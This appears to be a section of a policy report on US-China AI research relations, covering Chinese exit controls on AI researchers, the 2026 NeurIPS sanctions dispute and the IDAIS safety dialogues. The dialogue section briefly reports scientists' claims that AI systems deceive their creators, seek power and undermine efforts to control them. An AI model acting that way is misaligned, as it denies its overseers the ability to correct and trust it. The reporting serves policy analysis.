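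American and Chinese researchers worked together most in materials engineering, materials chemistry and nanotechnology. All three fields have military uses, so it is hard to separate the effect of the number of ties from that of the sensitivity of the research. Who was investigated seems to have depended more on the NIH's own decision to act than on the number of ties. The NIH was the first research agency to investigate foreign ties and apparently the most active, although none of those three fields is biomedical.

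The experiment with imaginary proposals also suggests that rivalry was a factor. The preference for a German partner was about as strong in environmental science as in robotics, which would be surprising if respondents had been thinking mainly about what could leak from each field. The share of Americans with an unfavorable view of China rose from about 55 percent in 2015 to 81 percent in 2024, according to a Pew survey that Flynn and colleagues cite.

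Rivalry therefore seems the best explanation for the restrictions, but the density of ties between American and Chinese scientists probably influenced how many people they affected. A prosecutor can only charge a scientist with hiding a Chinese tie if the tie exists, so more ties mean more scientists who could be prosecuted for incomplete forms, even if no secrets leak.

A government may restrict scientific cooperation with another country even when there is little of it. In 2011 Congress barred NASA from spending money on bilateral cooperation with China without special permission, although the two countries were doing very little joint space work.

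## China's travel controls on AI researchers

China has tightened control over its own citizens, including over which leading AI researchers may go abroad. The American restrictions, by contrast, mostly affected Chinese people who wanted to come to the United States and the scientists who worked with them.

Some Chinese researchers needed permission to travel long before AI became a concern. *Beijing Entrenches Asymmetric Closed-Door Strategy* (Nye and Sun, 2026) describes internal documents from a ministry, a provincial department and a university, dated 2015 to 2017. Registered staff had to hand their passports to the personnel office and apply for each trip separately, and they could not change an approved itinerary without asking again. Nuclear scientists and executives of state companies have faced similar rules for years. Private companies, which employ much of China's best AI talent,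 were largely exempt.

### From advice to approval

At the end of February 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States. *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* (Timsina, 2025) reports that officials feared travelers would reveal confidential information about China's progress, or that the United States would detain executives and use them as bargaining chips. The second fear had a precedent, because Canada had arrested Meng Wanzhou, an executive of the Chinese technology company Huawei, at American request in 2018.

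GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel* attributes the warnings, which were not a formal ban, to officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang province. People who traveled anyway had to report on their contacts when they returned, according to Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Authorities Instruct AI Entrepreneurs to Avoid Visiting the US*.

In March 2025, news spread that DeepSeek was restricting its employees' travel. It was unclear whether the company or the government had ordered this, or how many of its roughly 130 employees it affected, according to The Decoder's *China's Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns*. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reports that employers have asked top engineers for their passports because their work might give them access to state or commercial secrets. Employers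 sometimes present this as company policy and sometimes as government guidance, which makes it hard to tell what the government has decided.

Some engineers at private firms also had to tell the authorities about planned trips, though they did not always need permission. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that selected founders, researchers and executives at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed approval before going abroad. *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, the report as carried by The Straits Times, calls it unusual for the government to extend such controls to private companies. In late September Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives also needed approval, even for short trips. Officials had already notified several people and planned to add more, according to Business Standard's *China broadens travel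 curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*.

Reports of the advice, the approval requirement and its extension to families all come from unnamed sources. China's industry ministry did not answer Bloomberg's questions. Two news organizations have described the same trend over nineteen months, so the controls very probably exist, but whom they cover is much less certain.

### The Manus founders

Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks for its user. Its developer started in China but moved its legal home and about 40 core technical staff to Singapore in mid-2025. Meta then bought the company for about $2 billion.

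In March 2026 Chinese authorities summoned two of the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to Beijing and barred them from leaving while officials reviewed the sale, according to a *Financial Times* report that Nye and Sun cite. On 27 April the government prohibited the acquisition and ordered both companies to undo it. This was the first refusal that the responsible agency had publicly announced under the review system, which dated from 2011.

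China publishes a catalogue of technologies that it bans from export or allows to be exported only with a license. In the Manus case, the government claimed jurisdiction because the company had developed its model architecture, training data and know-how in China. It cited no catalogue entry for AI agents.

Although the founders had moved to Singapore, Chinese officials could still hold them when they returned to China. Other founders who have moved abroad now have a reason to avoid visiting. Chinese researchers in the United States who already worried about being readmitted after a visit home may now also worry that China will not let them leave.

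### The exit rules of September 2026

On 31 July 2026 the official news agency Xinhua published State Council Order No. 841, a new regulation on entering and leaving China that took effect on 15 September. Article 4 allows the commerce ministry and other departments to stop citizens from leaving if those citizens violate "export control, technology import-export administration, or other regulations" in ways that may endanger industrial or technological security. The quotation is from the translation in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026).

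Unlike the approval requirement, Article 4 lets officials act only after a violation. *841 号令深度解读* (Song and Guan, 2026), an analysis by the Chinese law firm Han Kun, concludes that the order creates no general duty to ask permission before leaving.

Sources disagree about how much the requirement of a violation limits officials. An unnamed professor at a Chinese police university, quoted in Global Times' *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won’t restrict normal activities* (2026), argues that the requirement protects normal business trips and academic exchanges. CISTEC, a Japanese trade-control organization, thinks the provision also gives officials a clear legal basis for exit bans on broader national security grounds, and mentions the Manus case.

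The text favors the professor, but it gives officials a lot of discretion. The phrase "other regulations" leaves the list of relevant rules open-ended, and the danger need only be possible. Bans for crimes committed abroad last between six months and three years, while Article 4 sets no time limit for technology cases. Officials must normally give written reasons and explain how to appeal, but Article 6 lets them say nothing if an explanation could affect national security. Mark Jia, a law professor quoted in ETV Bharat's *China Can Block Citizens From Leaving The Country Over National Security* (2026), warns that this exception could easily make the protections meaningless because China defines national security so broadly.

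China's immigration administration told Global Times that the order does not affect ordinary tourism, family visits, study or business. The later report about executives' families is consistent with this, because the approval requirement is a separate system. Global Times also notes that the United States can refuse a passport to someone whose activities abroad seriously damage national security. In the 1950s, the American government went further and kept Qian Xuesen from leaving.

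More AI work may soon fall under Article 4. In October 2026 the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The draft covers the core technology of models that have at least 2 trillion parameters and are trained on "important data", as well as models that rank among the world's top ten on measures such as performance. It exempts open-source technology and research already in the public domain. If the draft becomes law, a researcher who sends controlled technology abroad without a required license could face an exit ban as well as the usual penalties.

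### Who has to ask, and who decides

An AI researcher in China may therefore come under any of three systems, which the government applies in different ways.

| System | Who it covers | Criterion | Who decides | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passport custody | Registered staff of government offices, public institutions and state companies | The person's post | Employer or supervising department | Internal documents |
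| AI approval list | Selected people at private firms, and some relatives | Importance to the country | "Relevant authorities", not named | Unnamed sources |
| Exit ban under Article 4 | Any Chinese citizen | A violation that may endanger industrial or technological security | Commerce ministry and other national departments | Published regulation |

Officials choose whom to put on the AI list by assessing each person's importance, not just their seniority or employer. A young researcher with an unusual skill could presumably be on it while a more senior manager is not. The reports mention no exceptions for scientific conferences or safety meetings, and they don't describe how to appeal a refusal. They also omit how often officials refuse permission, which matters most because the list would be mainly a nuisance if they approved nearly every request.

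### Leaks, poaching and lost companies

The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission* attributes the 2025 advice to concerns about data leaks, technology theft and poaching. Meta has offered some recruits bonuses of $100 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI experts in private firms now required to secure approval*. The Manus sale added the fear of losing whole companies, although Bloomberg's sources said the approval requirement was not necessarily a response to the sale.

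Travel approval is better suited to preventing people from emigrating than to preventing careless talk abroad. It is a poorer defense still against deliberate leaks, because an engineer who wants to sell a model's design can send it from home.

The extension of the controls to families best fits the aim of preventing emigration. An executive's child is unlikely to have technical knowledge that needs protecting, but executives are less likely to emigrate if their families can't come with them. The government applied similar reasoning in the early 2010s, when it removed senior officials whose spouses and children had moved abroad, on the theory that such ties indicated disloyalty and exposed the officials to foreign pressure. Fear of detention abroad could also explain the family rule, since Meng Wanzhou, who was detained in Canada, is the daughter of Huawei's founder.

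None of the reports describes officials choosing people by how many American colleagues they have. China has also long restricted the travel of nuclear scientists, who have little contact with Americans today. Strategic value therefore explains who is on the list better than the number of American ties does. But ties to foreign companies gave Beijing a specific worry, because Manus could move to Singapore and find an American buyer.

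### What the controls may cost China

Companies covered by the rules may find it harder to recruit and keep staff. Chinese researchers abroad may decide not to return, and engineers in China may leave before they become important enough to be put on the list. A young engineer who turns down an American job offer and then succeeds in China may be unable to take one later.

This harm comes at an awkward time for China, because more of its researchers had been coming home. The figures for returnees end in 2025, before the approval requirement, so they can't show whether it has discouraged anyone from returning. American visa restrictions reduce the harm, since an engineer who can't get a visa loses less by staying in China.

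In June 2026 CNA suggested that elite researchers and founders might still have the connections and money to cross borders, while students and mid-career engineers would find it harder. The approval list, however, restricts the elite and leaves most others alone. If CNA is right about students and engineers, movement could decline at every level, though for different reasons.

The controls also make it harder for companies to do business abroad. Many Chinese AI firms want foreign customers, and a founder who has to wait for permission to travel may miss a meeting with one.

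### How Soviet exit permission differed

Soviet citizens needed an exit visa to go abroad, so Soviet controls covered every scientist. The Chinese list probably covers a small minority of the country's AI researchers. The Carnegie Endowment's figures imply that about 10,500 NeurIPS 2025 authors worked in China. A hypothetical list of 500 names, all from that group, would cover about 5 percent of it. The share of researchers who need some kind of permission to travel must be larger, because many work at public universities with their own rules.

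Soviet officials put great weight on political reliability. Applicants for foreign travel normally needed a reference from their workplace, signed by its director, its Party secretary and its trade union head. Officials also considered knowledge of secrets. The government cited this in 1975 when it refused to let Andrei Sakharov collect his Nobel Peace Prize in Oslo, although his dissent was at least as likely a reason. China reportedly starts with strategic value in choosing whom to list, but the list only determines who needs permission to travel. Political reliability may still weigh heavily when officials decide whether to grant it.

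The Soviet and Chinese approaches could bring different people to a safety meeting. Evgenii Velikhov could travel because the Soviet leadership trusted him, and that trust also allowed him to get seismometers into Kazakhstan. A comparably influential person at a Chinese AI company would probably be on the travel-control list because of their importance. Professors may get permission more easily, so a dialogue could include well-connected Chinese participants but hardly anyone who builds the most capable systems.

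Requiring approval could also help word of safety meetings reach officials. Officials who let a company researcher attend one are probably at least willing to hear what happened, and the 2025 advice already required travelers to report on their contacts. Moscow's control of its Pugwash delegates had a similar effect.

None of the reports on the travel controls names a participant in an AI safety dialogue whom Chinese authorities stopped from traveling. But such cases could easily stay hidden, because a researcher who is refused permission can claim to be too busy, and one whom officials have secretly banned under Article 4 might find out only at the border.

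The approval requirement applies to all foreign travel, so organizers can't avoid it by meeting in a third country such as Singapore, although that would have complied with the 2025 advice. Chinese participants wouldn't need approval for a meeting in China, but some Americans might be afraid to go. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) quotes the political scientist Chong Ja Ian on Min Zin, an American political analyst whom China detained in June 2026. The US government says China is holding him improperly, while the Chinese government says he is suspected of breaking Chinese law. Video calls need no exit permission, but participants will probably be less candid if they suspect that either government is listening.

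## The NeurIPS sanctions dispute of March 2026

On 23 March 2026, the organizers of NeurIPS released a handbook that appeared to bar Huawei and dozens of other Chinese organizations from submitting papers. Four days later, after Chinese scientific societies had called for a boycott, the organizers apologized and narrowed the rule. Unlike visa limits and travel controls, this restriction came from a scientific body, and it affected one of the few institutions that American and Chinese AI researchers both depend on.

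The NeurIPS Foundation, an American non-profit based in San Diego, runs the NeurIPS conference, which began in 1987. Researchers submit papers there because their peers will read them, and companies come to recruit. Anyone can start a rival conference, but it is of little use until most of the field moves to it. The Wire China reports that in 2025 China overtook the United States in papers presented and Tsinghua University replaced Google as the largest contributor.

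Chinese researchers have much less influence over the foundation. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy*, a 2026 blog analysis of the dispute, notes that in 2025 no member of the foundation's board came from an institution in mainland China. The committee that organizes each year's meeting is more mixed and in 2026 included people from Peking University and the Chinese company Ant Group.

### Sanctions lists and peer review

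American sanctions law binds the foundation wherever it holds the conference, so choosing Sydney for the 2026 meeting, with satellite meetings in Atlanta and Paris, made no legal difference.

The foundation wrote in the handbook that the law forbade it to provide "services" to people representing sanctioned institutions, and that services included peer review, editing and publishing. It linked to a search tool run by the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the US Treasury office that enforces economic sanctions. The tool searches several lists with very different legal effects. The Commerce Department keeps another well-known list, which is separate.

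| List | Agency | What it restricts | Does the corrected NeurIPS rule bar those on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons (SDN) | Treasury | Almost all dealings with Americans, including services | Yes |
| Non-SDN Chinese Military-Industrial Complex Companies | Treasury | Trade in the companies' securities | No |
| Entity List | Commerce | Exports of American technology | No, unless they are also on the SDN list |

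Anyone who searched for Huawei or the chipmaker SMIC with the tool would find them on the list that restricts trade in securities. WIRED's *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics* says that the United States limits business with such companies but has no rules about their academic publishing or conference participation. The Wire China reports that the ban also appeared to cover their collaborators, so a university team could have had its paper excluded because of one coauthor at Huawei.

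Many news reports mixed up the lists. Yicai Global (2026) wrote that NeurIPS had excluded institutions on the Entity List. Global Times' *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy* named the SDN list, which it said included 873 Chinese entities. But the sentence it quotes from the "original" handbook closely matches the corrected rule in NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility*. If the foundation had limited the ban to the SDN list from the start, Huawei could have submitted papers.

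The law on peer review is unclear even for organizations on the SDN list. OFAC once ruled that journals needed permission to edit papers from embargoed countries. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* recounts that OFAC reversed this ruling in 2004, so engineering journals could continue to review and copyedit work from Iran, Cuba and elsewhere. Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reports that OFAC warned that substantially rewriting or coauthoring a paper might still count as a prohibited service.

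That guidance dealt with whole countries under embargo, and it may not apply to organizations that OFAC has sanctioned by name. In a 2024 settlement, OFAC accepted that certain sanctioned people could speak at public conferences, but only under narrow conditions. Sanctions law also exempts "informational materials", but this exemption covers finished work more clearly than help in producing it. According to the blog analysis, no court has decided whether peer review is a service.

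### From the handbook to the apology

The China Computer Federation (CCF), the country's main society of computer scientists, responded on 25 March. It asked Chinese researchers not to review for NeurIPS or submit papers to it, and threatened to remove the conference from its list of recommended venues unless the organizers corrected the rule. Chinese universities use the list's grades when deciding on promotions.

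The CCF had reacted in much the same way in 2019, when the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) stopped Huawei employees from reviewing papers. The Commerce Department ended that dispute by clarifying that its export rules did not cover peer review. OFAC has not issued a similar clarification about its sanctions, so the foundation still has to rely on its lawyers' judgment.

Other Chinese bodies joined in on 26 March. The Chinese Association of Automation also called for a boycott. HK01's *國際學術會議NeurIPS依美國制裁名單禁投稿 多個中國機構反擊* reports that the association said it would remove NeurIPS from its own list, without the CCF's condition. The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), a state-linked federation of scientific societies, accused the organizers of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges", according to Tang's *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS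 Over Alleged Politicization* (2026).

Individual researchers also withdrew their help. Caixin reported that Tu Zhaopeng and Chang Heng, scientists at the Chinese company Tencent, had declined senior roles at the conference. Jiang Nan of the University of Illinois refused to review for the first time since 2020. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist in Singapore, announced that she would not review either, although she had no connection to a listed institution or a sanctioned country. Some accounts describe a wave of resignations among area chairs, who supervise the reviewers, while The Wire China describes scientists rejecting invitations to oversee reviews. It is unclear how many did so.

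The foundation posted a vague reply on 26 March. Yicai Global reported at 11:06 the next day that CAST had gone beyond criticism. In its *Statement* (2026), CAST said it would stop funding travel to NeurIPS 2026 and would no longer accept that year's NeurIPS papers as "representative achievements", the work that scientists list when they apply for CAST-funded projects.

NeurIPS apologized soon afterwards, Baptista reported for Reuters. The organizers blamed a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers, replaced the link, and limited the ban to organizations on the SDN list and those affiliated with them.

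The blog analysis dates CAST's penalties to 26 March, the day CAST first condemned the rule. That date makes the penalties look more influential than they probably were. The foundation had begun to respond before CAST acted, so the CCF's boycott, the refusals to review and criticism from outside China probably mattered more.

### A mistake or a policy?

The foundation's explanation is mostly convincing. It narrowed the rule without any change in the law, and no report describes American officials asking for the broader version. The original rule also didn't benefit the conference. Anthony Zador, an American neuroscientist, told The Transmitter that it would have been "pointless and self-destructive". Even the corrected rule wrongly places OFAC in the State Department, and an organization that makes this mistake in a correction could easily have linked to the wrong list.

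Besides the link, the text was also a problem because it referred to "sanctioned institutions" without saying which sanctions. Caixin reports that NeurIPS had never before explicitly tied submissions to sanctions compliance, so someone decided to add the clause, though probably not to exclude Huawei. Lawyers also have a reason to be overcautious, since accepting a paper from the wrong author might bring a penalty, which is worse than the complaints an overly broad ban brings.

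In its apology, NeurIPS (2026) wrote that the organizing committee was "particularly saddened to learn" of the miscommunication. This suggests that the foundation had not shown the committee the clause or explained its scope. A committee member in Beijing might have noticed the problem before publication.

Farrell and Newman's chokepoint effect requires a state to deliberately deny others the use of a hub. In this case, a private organization nearly produced the same result by misjudging its legal duties. Chinese scientists had good reason to worry either way, because a careless legal mistake could exclude them as quickly as a deliberate policy.

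### How much leverage did the boycott have?

The blog analysis attributes the quick reversal partly to China's importance to the conference. It estimates that institutions in mainland China produce 12 to 15 percent of accepted papers. That estimate looks much too low compared with the Carnegie Endowment's figure of 41 percent of authors.

The analysis also treats the loss of reviewers as a particularly serious threat, because a conference can't compensate for it by accepting fewer papers. But the seriousness of the loss depends on who stops submitting. NeurIPS had about 20,000 reviewers and 21,575 submissions in 2025. If, for example, each paper needs four reviews, each reviewer has to write about 4.3 on average.

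- If a quarter of the reviewers refuse but everyone still submits, the average rises to about 5.8.
- If authors also withhold 40 percent of the papers, it falls to about 3.5.

A complete boycott would therefore have given the remaining reviewers less work. It would have harmed NeurIPS mainly by removing a large share of the research that people come to see. The danger to the review process came from people who refused to review but still submitted papers, or who withdrew after the papers had arrived.

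Density clearly gave Chinese researchers influence. If the handbook had wrongly excluded a single university in a small country, the mistake might have gone uncorrected for months. But the foundation was free to give way because the law had never required the broader ban. It kept the ban on entities on the SDN list, including Chinese ones, although most of those presumably don't write machine learning papers. If the US government had ordered it to exclude Huawei, the foundation would probably have complied and accepted the loss of many Chinese authors.

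CAST's penalties also mattered because many Chinese scientists wanted to go to NeurIPS. The penalties fell on those scientists rather than on the foundation, and they remained in effect after the rule they were meant to punish had ended.

### After the apology

CAST did not restore the funding. In a second announcement a few days later, it said scientists could still attend with money from elsewhere and that it would not interfere with their right to submit papers. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *中國科協：不資助學者參加2026年NeurIPS會議* reports that researchers could apply to have their 2026 papers recognized, subject to assessment by the relevant national society. CAST would continue to accept papers from 2025 and earlier, and left open what it would do from 2027. These terms reduced the loss of credit and, at least officially, the political risk of submitting.

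Some researchers remained nervous. In April, a former NeurIPS area chair in China told The Wire China that many colleagues had decided not to submit because others might consider it "politically incorrect" and their careers might suffer. Another researcher was undecided, partly because his coauthors worked in different places under different constraints. A penalty on Chinese authors can therefore also make a joint paper less likely to be submitted, even when its American authors want to submit it.

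The CCF apparently did not carry out its threat. myhuiban's *Conference Information*, an unofficial directory, still listed NeurIPS with the CCF's top grade in late May, and Shanghai Jiao Tong University's page *CCF推荐的国际学术会议 (软件工程 + 人工智能)* did the same in June. Both could have been out of date, but the CCF had threatened to act only if NeurIPS did not make a correction, and NeurIPS had made one.

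The best evidence of a lasting boycott would be a fall in Chinese submissions to NeurIPS 2026, but a breakdown by country does not seem to be public. Results from other large conferences show that China's position was strong before the dispute. 鉅亨網's *AI研究格局巨變* reports that institutions in mainland China contributed to 43.7 percent of the papers accepted at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), and American ones to 31.9 percent. 网易's *ICML 2026全景报告* (2026) reports that Chinese papers also dominated that year's International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Researchers had submitted their papers to both conferences before the dispute, so neither result can show the dispute's effect.

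Submissions to a third conference suggest that Chinese researchers may ignore an official downgrade. The CCF lowered the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) from grade A to grade B, but Chinese researchers still sent it more than 4,000 papers in 2026, over 60 percent of all submissions. 雷峰网's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局* concludes that people overestimate the effect of CCF grades. The comparison with NeurIPS is loose, because submitting to a conference with a lower grade does not suggest disloyalty, and some authors may have submitted before they heard about the downgrade.

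At least one prominent scientist still took part in NeurIPS. On 2 December, NetEase's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026) reported that Liu Tie-Yan had become the first invited speaker from a university or research institute in mainland China.

Chinese attendance at the Sydney meeting, which opens on 6 December, will be hard to interpret. CAST's refusal to pay could reduce it, but so could visas and China's own travel controls. At IJCAI in Germany that August, 669 people from China registered, more than from any other country. Far fewer seemed to be in the hall, which one organizer blamed on visa refusals.

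### Towards separate conferences

The dispute strengthened the case in China for conferences outside American control. CAST redirected its NeurIPS money to domestic meetings and to foreign ones it considered fair. Within about two weeks of the handbook's release, national scientific bodies had asked the organizers of Chinese AI conferences how the conferences could become more competitive. Lijun Wu, a Chinese member of the NeurIPS organizing committee, wrote on social media, "We cannot always tie our destiny to rules formulated by others."

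Switching to another leading conference would not help much, because American non-profits also run ICML and ICLR. Moving the NeurIPS Foundation out of the United States, as some researchers suggested, would not free American reviewers from sanctions law, which applies to American individuals as well as organizations. A conference run from Beijing would avoid American jurisdiction but would depend on Chinese law, which could make foreign researchers just as uneasy.

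A purely Chinese venue would also start with a smaller audience. Mainland Chinese institutions had the most papers at ICLR 2026, but American institutions had about 40 percent of the oral presentations and Chinese ones about 30 percent. Chinese researchers who want researchers at those American institutions to read their work have a reason to keep submitting to shared conferences. CAST can weaken that reason by giving more credit for domestic papers, but it can't make Americans attend a Chinese conference.

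NeurIPS connects American and Chinese researchers through their work, and the March dispute was about access to publication, not the dangers of AI. But if the two sides held separate conferences, talks about those dangers would be harder to hold, because organizers could no longer attach them, as Pugwash did, to a scientific meeting that both sides attend.

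## American–Chinese dialogues on AI safety

A few dozen scientists and policy experts from China and the West meet to discuss the dangers of AI. Their main forum, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), is the closest current counterpart to Pugwash. It began in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. The conveners were Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University. According to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023), they wanted to build a shared understanding of the risks, inform talks between governments, and prepare for cooperation against the worst outcomes, including human extinction.

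The Safe AI Forum supports the meetings. It takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, according to the organizers' page *International Dialogues on AI Safety*.

### From Ditchley Park to Shanghai

The participants at Ditchley Park called for coordinated global action on safety research and governance. Bengio wanted developers to demonstrate that their approach was safe before training or deploying a system. According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, Russell agreed that developers who couldn't do this should not build the system.

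The group made its best-known demands in Beijing on 10–11 March 2024. The signatories wanted to ban AI systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, help build weapons of mass destruction or conduct cyberattacks. They called these limits "red lines" and presented them the next day to senior Chinese officials and company heads.

They also wrote that scientific and governmental coordination had "helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe" during the Cold War. The claim is hard to test, because nuclear deterrence and luck may also have prevented war. Even for one treaty, the evidence that scientists' meetings were decisive is incomplete.

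A red line is of little use without a way to tell when a system is getting close to it. In Venice that September, the group proposed a procedure for detecting this, which Gardels reprints in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*.

1. Experts set early-warning thresholds, which are levels of capability that suggest a model may be near a red line.
2. Developers of models below the thresholds do only limited testing.
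3. Developers of more capable models submit a "safety case", a documented argument that the probability of harm is low. Governments could require independent experts to approve it before further training or release.
4. After release, automated checks confirm that the assumptions in the safety case still hold, and shut the model down safely if someone runs it outside the conditions it was designed for.

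The Venice signatories also wanted an international body to bring national safety authorities together. They proposed funds for independent research on safety and verification, which would eventually grow to a third of AI research and development. Verification could rely on audits or mechanisms built into AI chips. They argued that trusted verification had let states reach agreements before despite geopolitical tensions, presumably referring to arms control.

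The Shanghai meeting of July 2025 focused on deception. Its signatories wrote that some AI systems already showed the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. They had called for a ban on deceptive systems sixteen months earlier, and now asked for mandatory safety evaluations, red lines that an international body could help verify, and systems designed to be safe from the start.

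| Meeting | Signatories | Staff of companies that develop large models | Main demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, October 2023 | 19 | 0 | Coordinated action on research and governance |
| Beijing, March 2024 | 24 | 2 | Red lines |
| Venice, September 2024 | 32 | 2 | Safety cases, emergency plans and verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | 32 | 2 | Mandatory evaluations and verifiable red lines |

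The counts are based on the names and affiliations in International Dialogues on AI Safety's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*. China Focus also mentions a fifth session, in London.

### Who signs the statements

The four statements have 107 signatures from 58 people. Thirty signed only one statement, and fourteen signed at least three. Seven signed all four: the conveners, the governance specialist Gillian Hadfield, and Adam Gleave and Fynn Heide, who lead organizations that have helped run the meetings. Signatures are an imperfect record of attendance. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, attended the Shanghai meeting but is not among the signatories.

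Twenty-five of the 58 participants worked in mainland China and about fifteen in the United States, including four at the Safe AI Forum. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most famous, work in Canada. IDAIS is therefore a less direct channel between Americans and Chinese than the bilateral study group that grew out of Pugwash was between Americans and Soviets.

It also has only fourteen regulars, in line with the ten to fifteen that Szilard had proposed. Even if all 25 signatories from mainland China had been among the roughly 10,500 NeurIPS 2025 authors who worked there, they would have made up only one in 420. Joint research has grown without producing a comparably large group of people who discuss restraint.

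Past ties still seem to matter in the group. Six of the fourteen regulars work in China, and at least four of those have studied or worked in the United States. Yao taught at several American universities before moving to Tsinghua in 2004. Ya-Qin Zhang has a doctorate from George Washington University and worked for Microsoft. Xue Lan, who studies public policy, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, and Zhang HongJiang worked at Hewlett-Packard's laboratory in California. A fifth regular, Fu Ying, has a different kind of access as a former vice foreign minister.

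These careers resemble those of the physicists who opened nuclear talks with China and support the idea that working ties can help create a policy channel. But most of these ties go back decades, to a time when far fewer Chinese researchers worked on AI in America. Leading Chinese scientists of that generation often had American experience, so four out of six may be no more than we would expect. The younger researchers who now work together in much larger numbers might join such talks later in their careers.

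Some of the organizers met through policy work rather than joint technical papers. China Focus traces both Heide and Brian Tse, who founded the Beijing organization Concordia AI, to the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford.

Coauthorship is harder to interpret, because a joint paper can result from a dialogue rather than lead to one. In May 2024 Bengio, Hinton, Russell and Hadfield published an article on extreme risks from AI in *Science* with Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Xue Lan. Given its subject, the article is better evidence of their shared concern than of ordinary research turning into a policy channel.

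Only five signatories worked for companies that develop large models. Four were Chinese: Zhang Peng and Tang Jie of Zhipu, Li Hang of ByteDance, and Zhu Yibo of StepFun. The fifth was Sam Bowman of Anthropic, who signed twice. None of the signatories listed a post at OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

### Other unofficial talks

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy have discussed AI and national security since October 2019. According to China Focus, they have held twelve rounds, funded by private foundations, with delegations of nearly 40 experts. In 2024 they published a glossary of AI terms with parallel American and Chinese definitions, which they updated in January 2026. The glossary is modest, but two governments that define a term differently could sign the same agreement and later disagree about what they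 had promised.

On 10 March 2026, researchers from the Safe AI Forum met Chinese scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai. They compared the two countries' rules for the most capable AI systems and discussed international coordination. Yaqi Li, who describes the meeting in China Focus, has held research posts at Fudan, so is not a detached observer.

American and Chinese researchers can also meet in Singapore. Its government hosted a conference in 2025 that produced a list of research priorities with 88 signatories from eleven countries, and a second exchange followed in May 2026. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) names Xiao Yajun of Huawei, although NeurIPS had appeared to ban the company's papers that March. It also names Tan Zhi Xuan, who had refused to review for NeurIPS the same month.

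### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to begin talks on AI safety, and officials from the two governments held their first dialogue in Geneva in May 2024. *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (Sun, 2026) says the dialogue covered the technology's risks, global governance and other shared concerns, while *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) describes it as a meeting about military uses. In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should always control nuclear weapons.

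Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a new round of AI safety talks in Beijing in May 2026 (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). Officials first held these talks in September as part of trade consultations (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Two economic officials, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, led the talks.

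After Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and promised another exchange by November. China's version of the announcement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), uses the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" but is otherwise nearly identical.

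Neither text defines "incident". An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether the term covers a stolen model, an intrusion that uses AI or a market crash, and who would answer at each end. In the same article, the researcher Christopher LaRoche doubts that either government yet has a way to assure the other that an attack by runaway AI agents on sensitive infrastructure was not deliberate.

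A hotline solves only part of this problem, because a government that had ordered an attack would also have reason to call and deny it. Suppose, for illustration, that Beijing thinks an attack is equally likely to be accidental or deliberate. If Washington would call after 95 percent of accidents and 80 percent of deliberate attacks, the call raises the probability of an accident from 50 percent to only 54:

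0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 0.54

Records of what the agents did would be more convincing, as long as specialists from both countries could check them, as American and Soviet seismologists checked their measurements. Scientists who already know each other could help with this even if they had no influence on the decision to set up the channel.

On 10 November Bessent described the dialogue's aims more fully, saying he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

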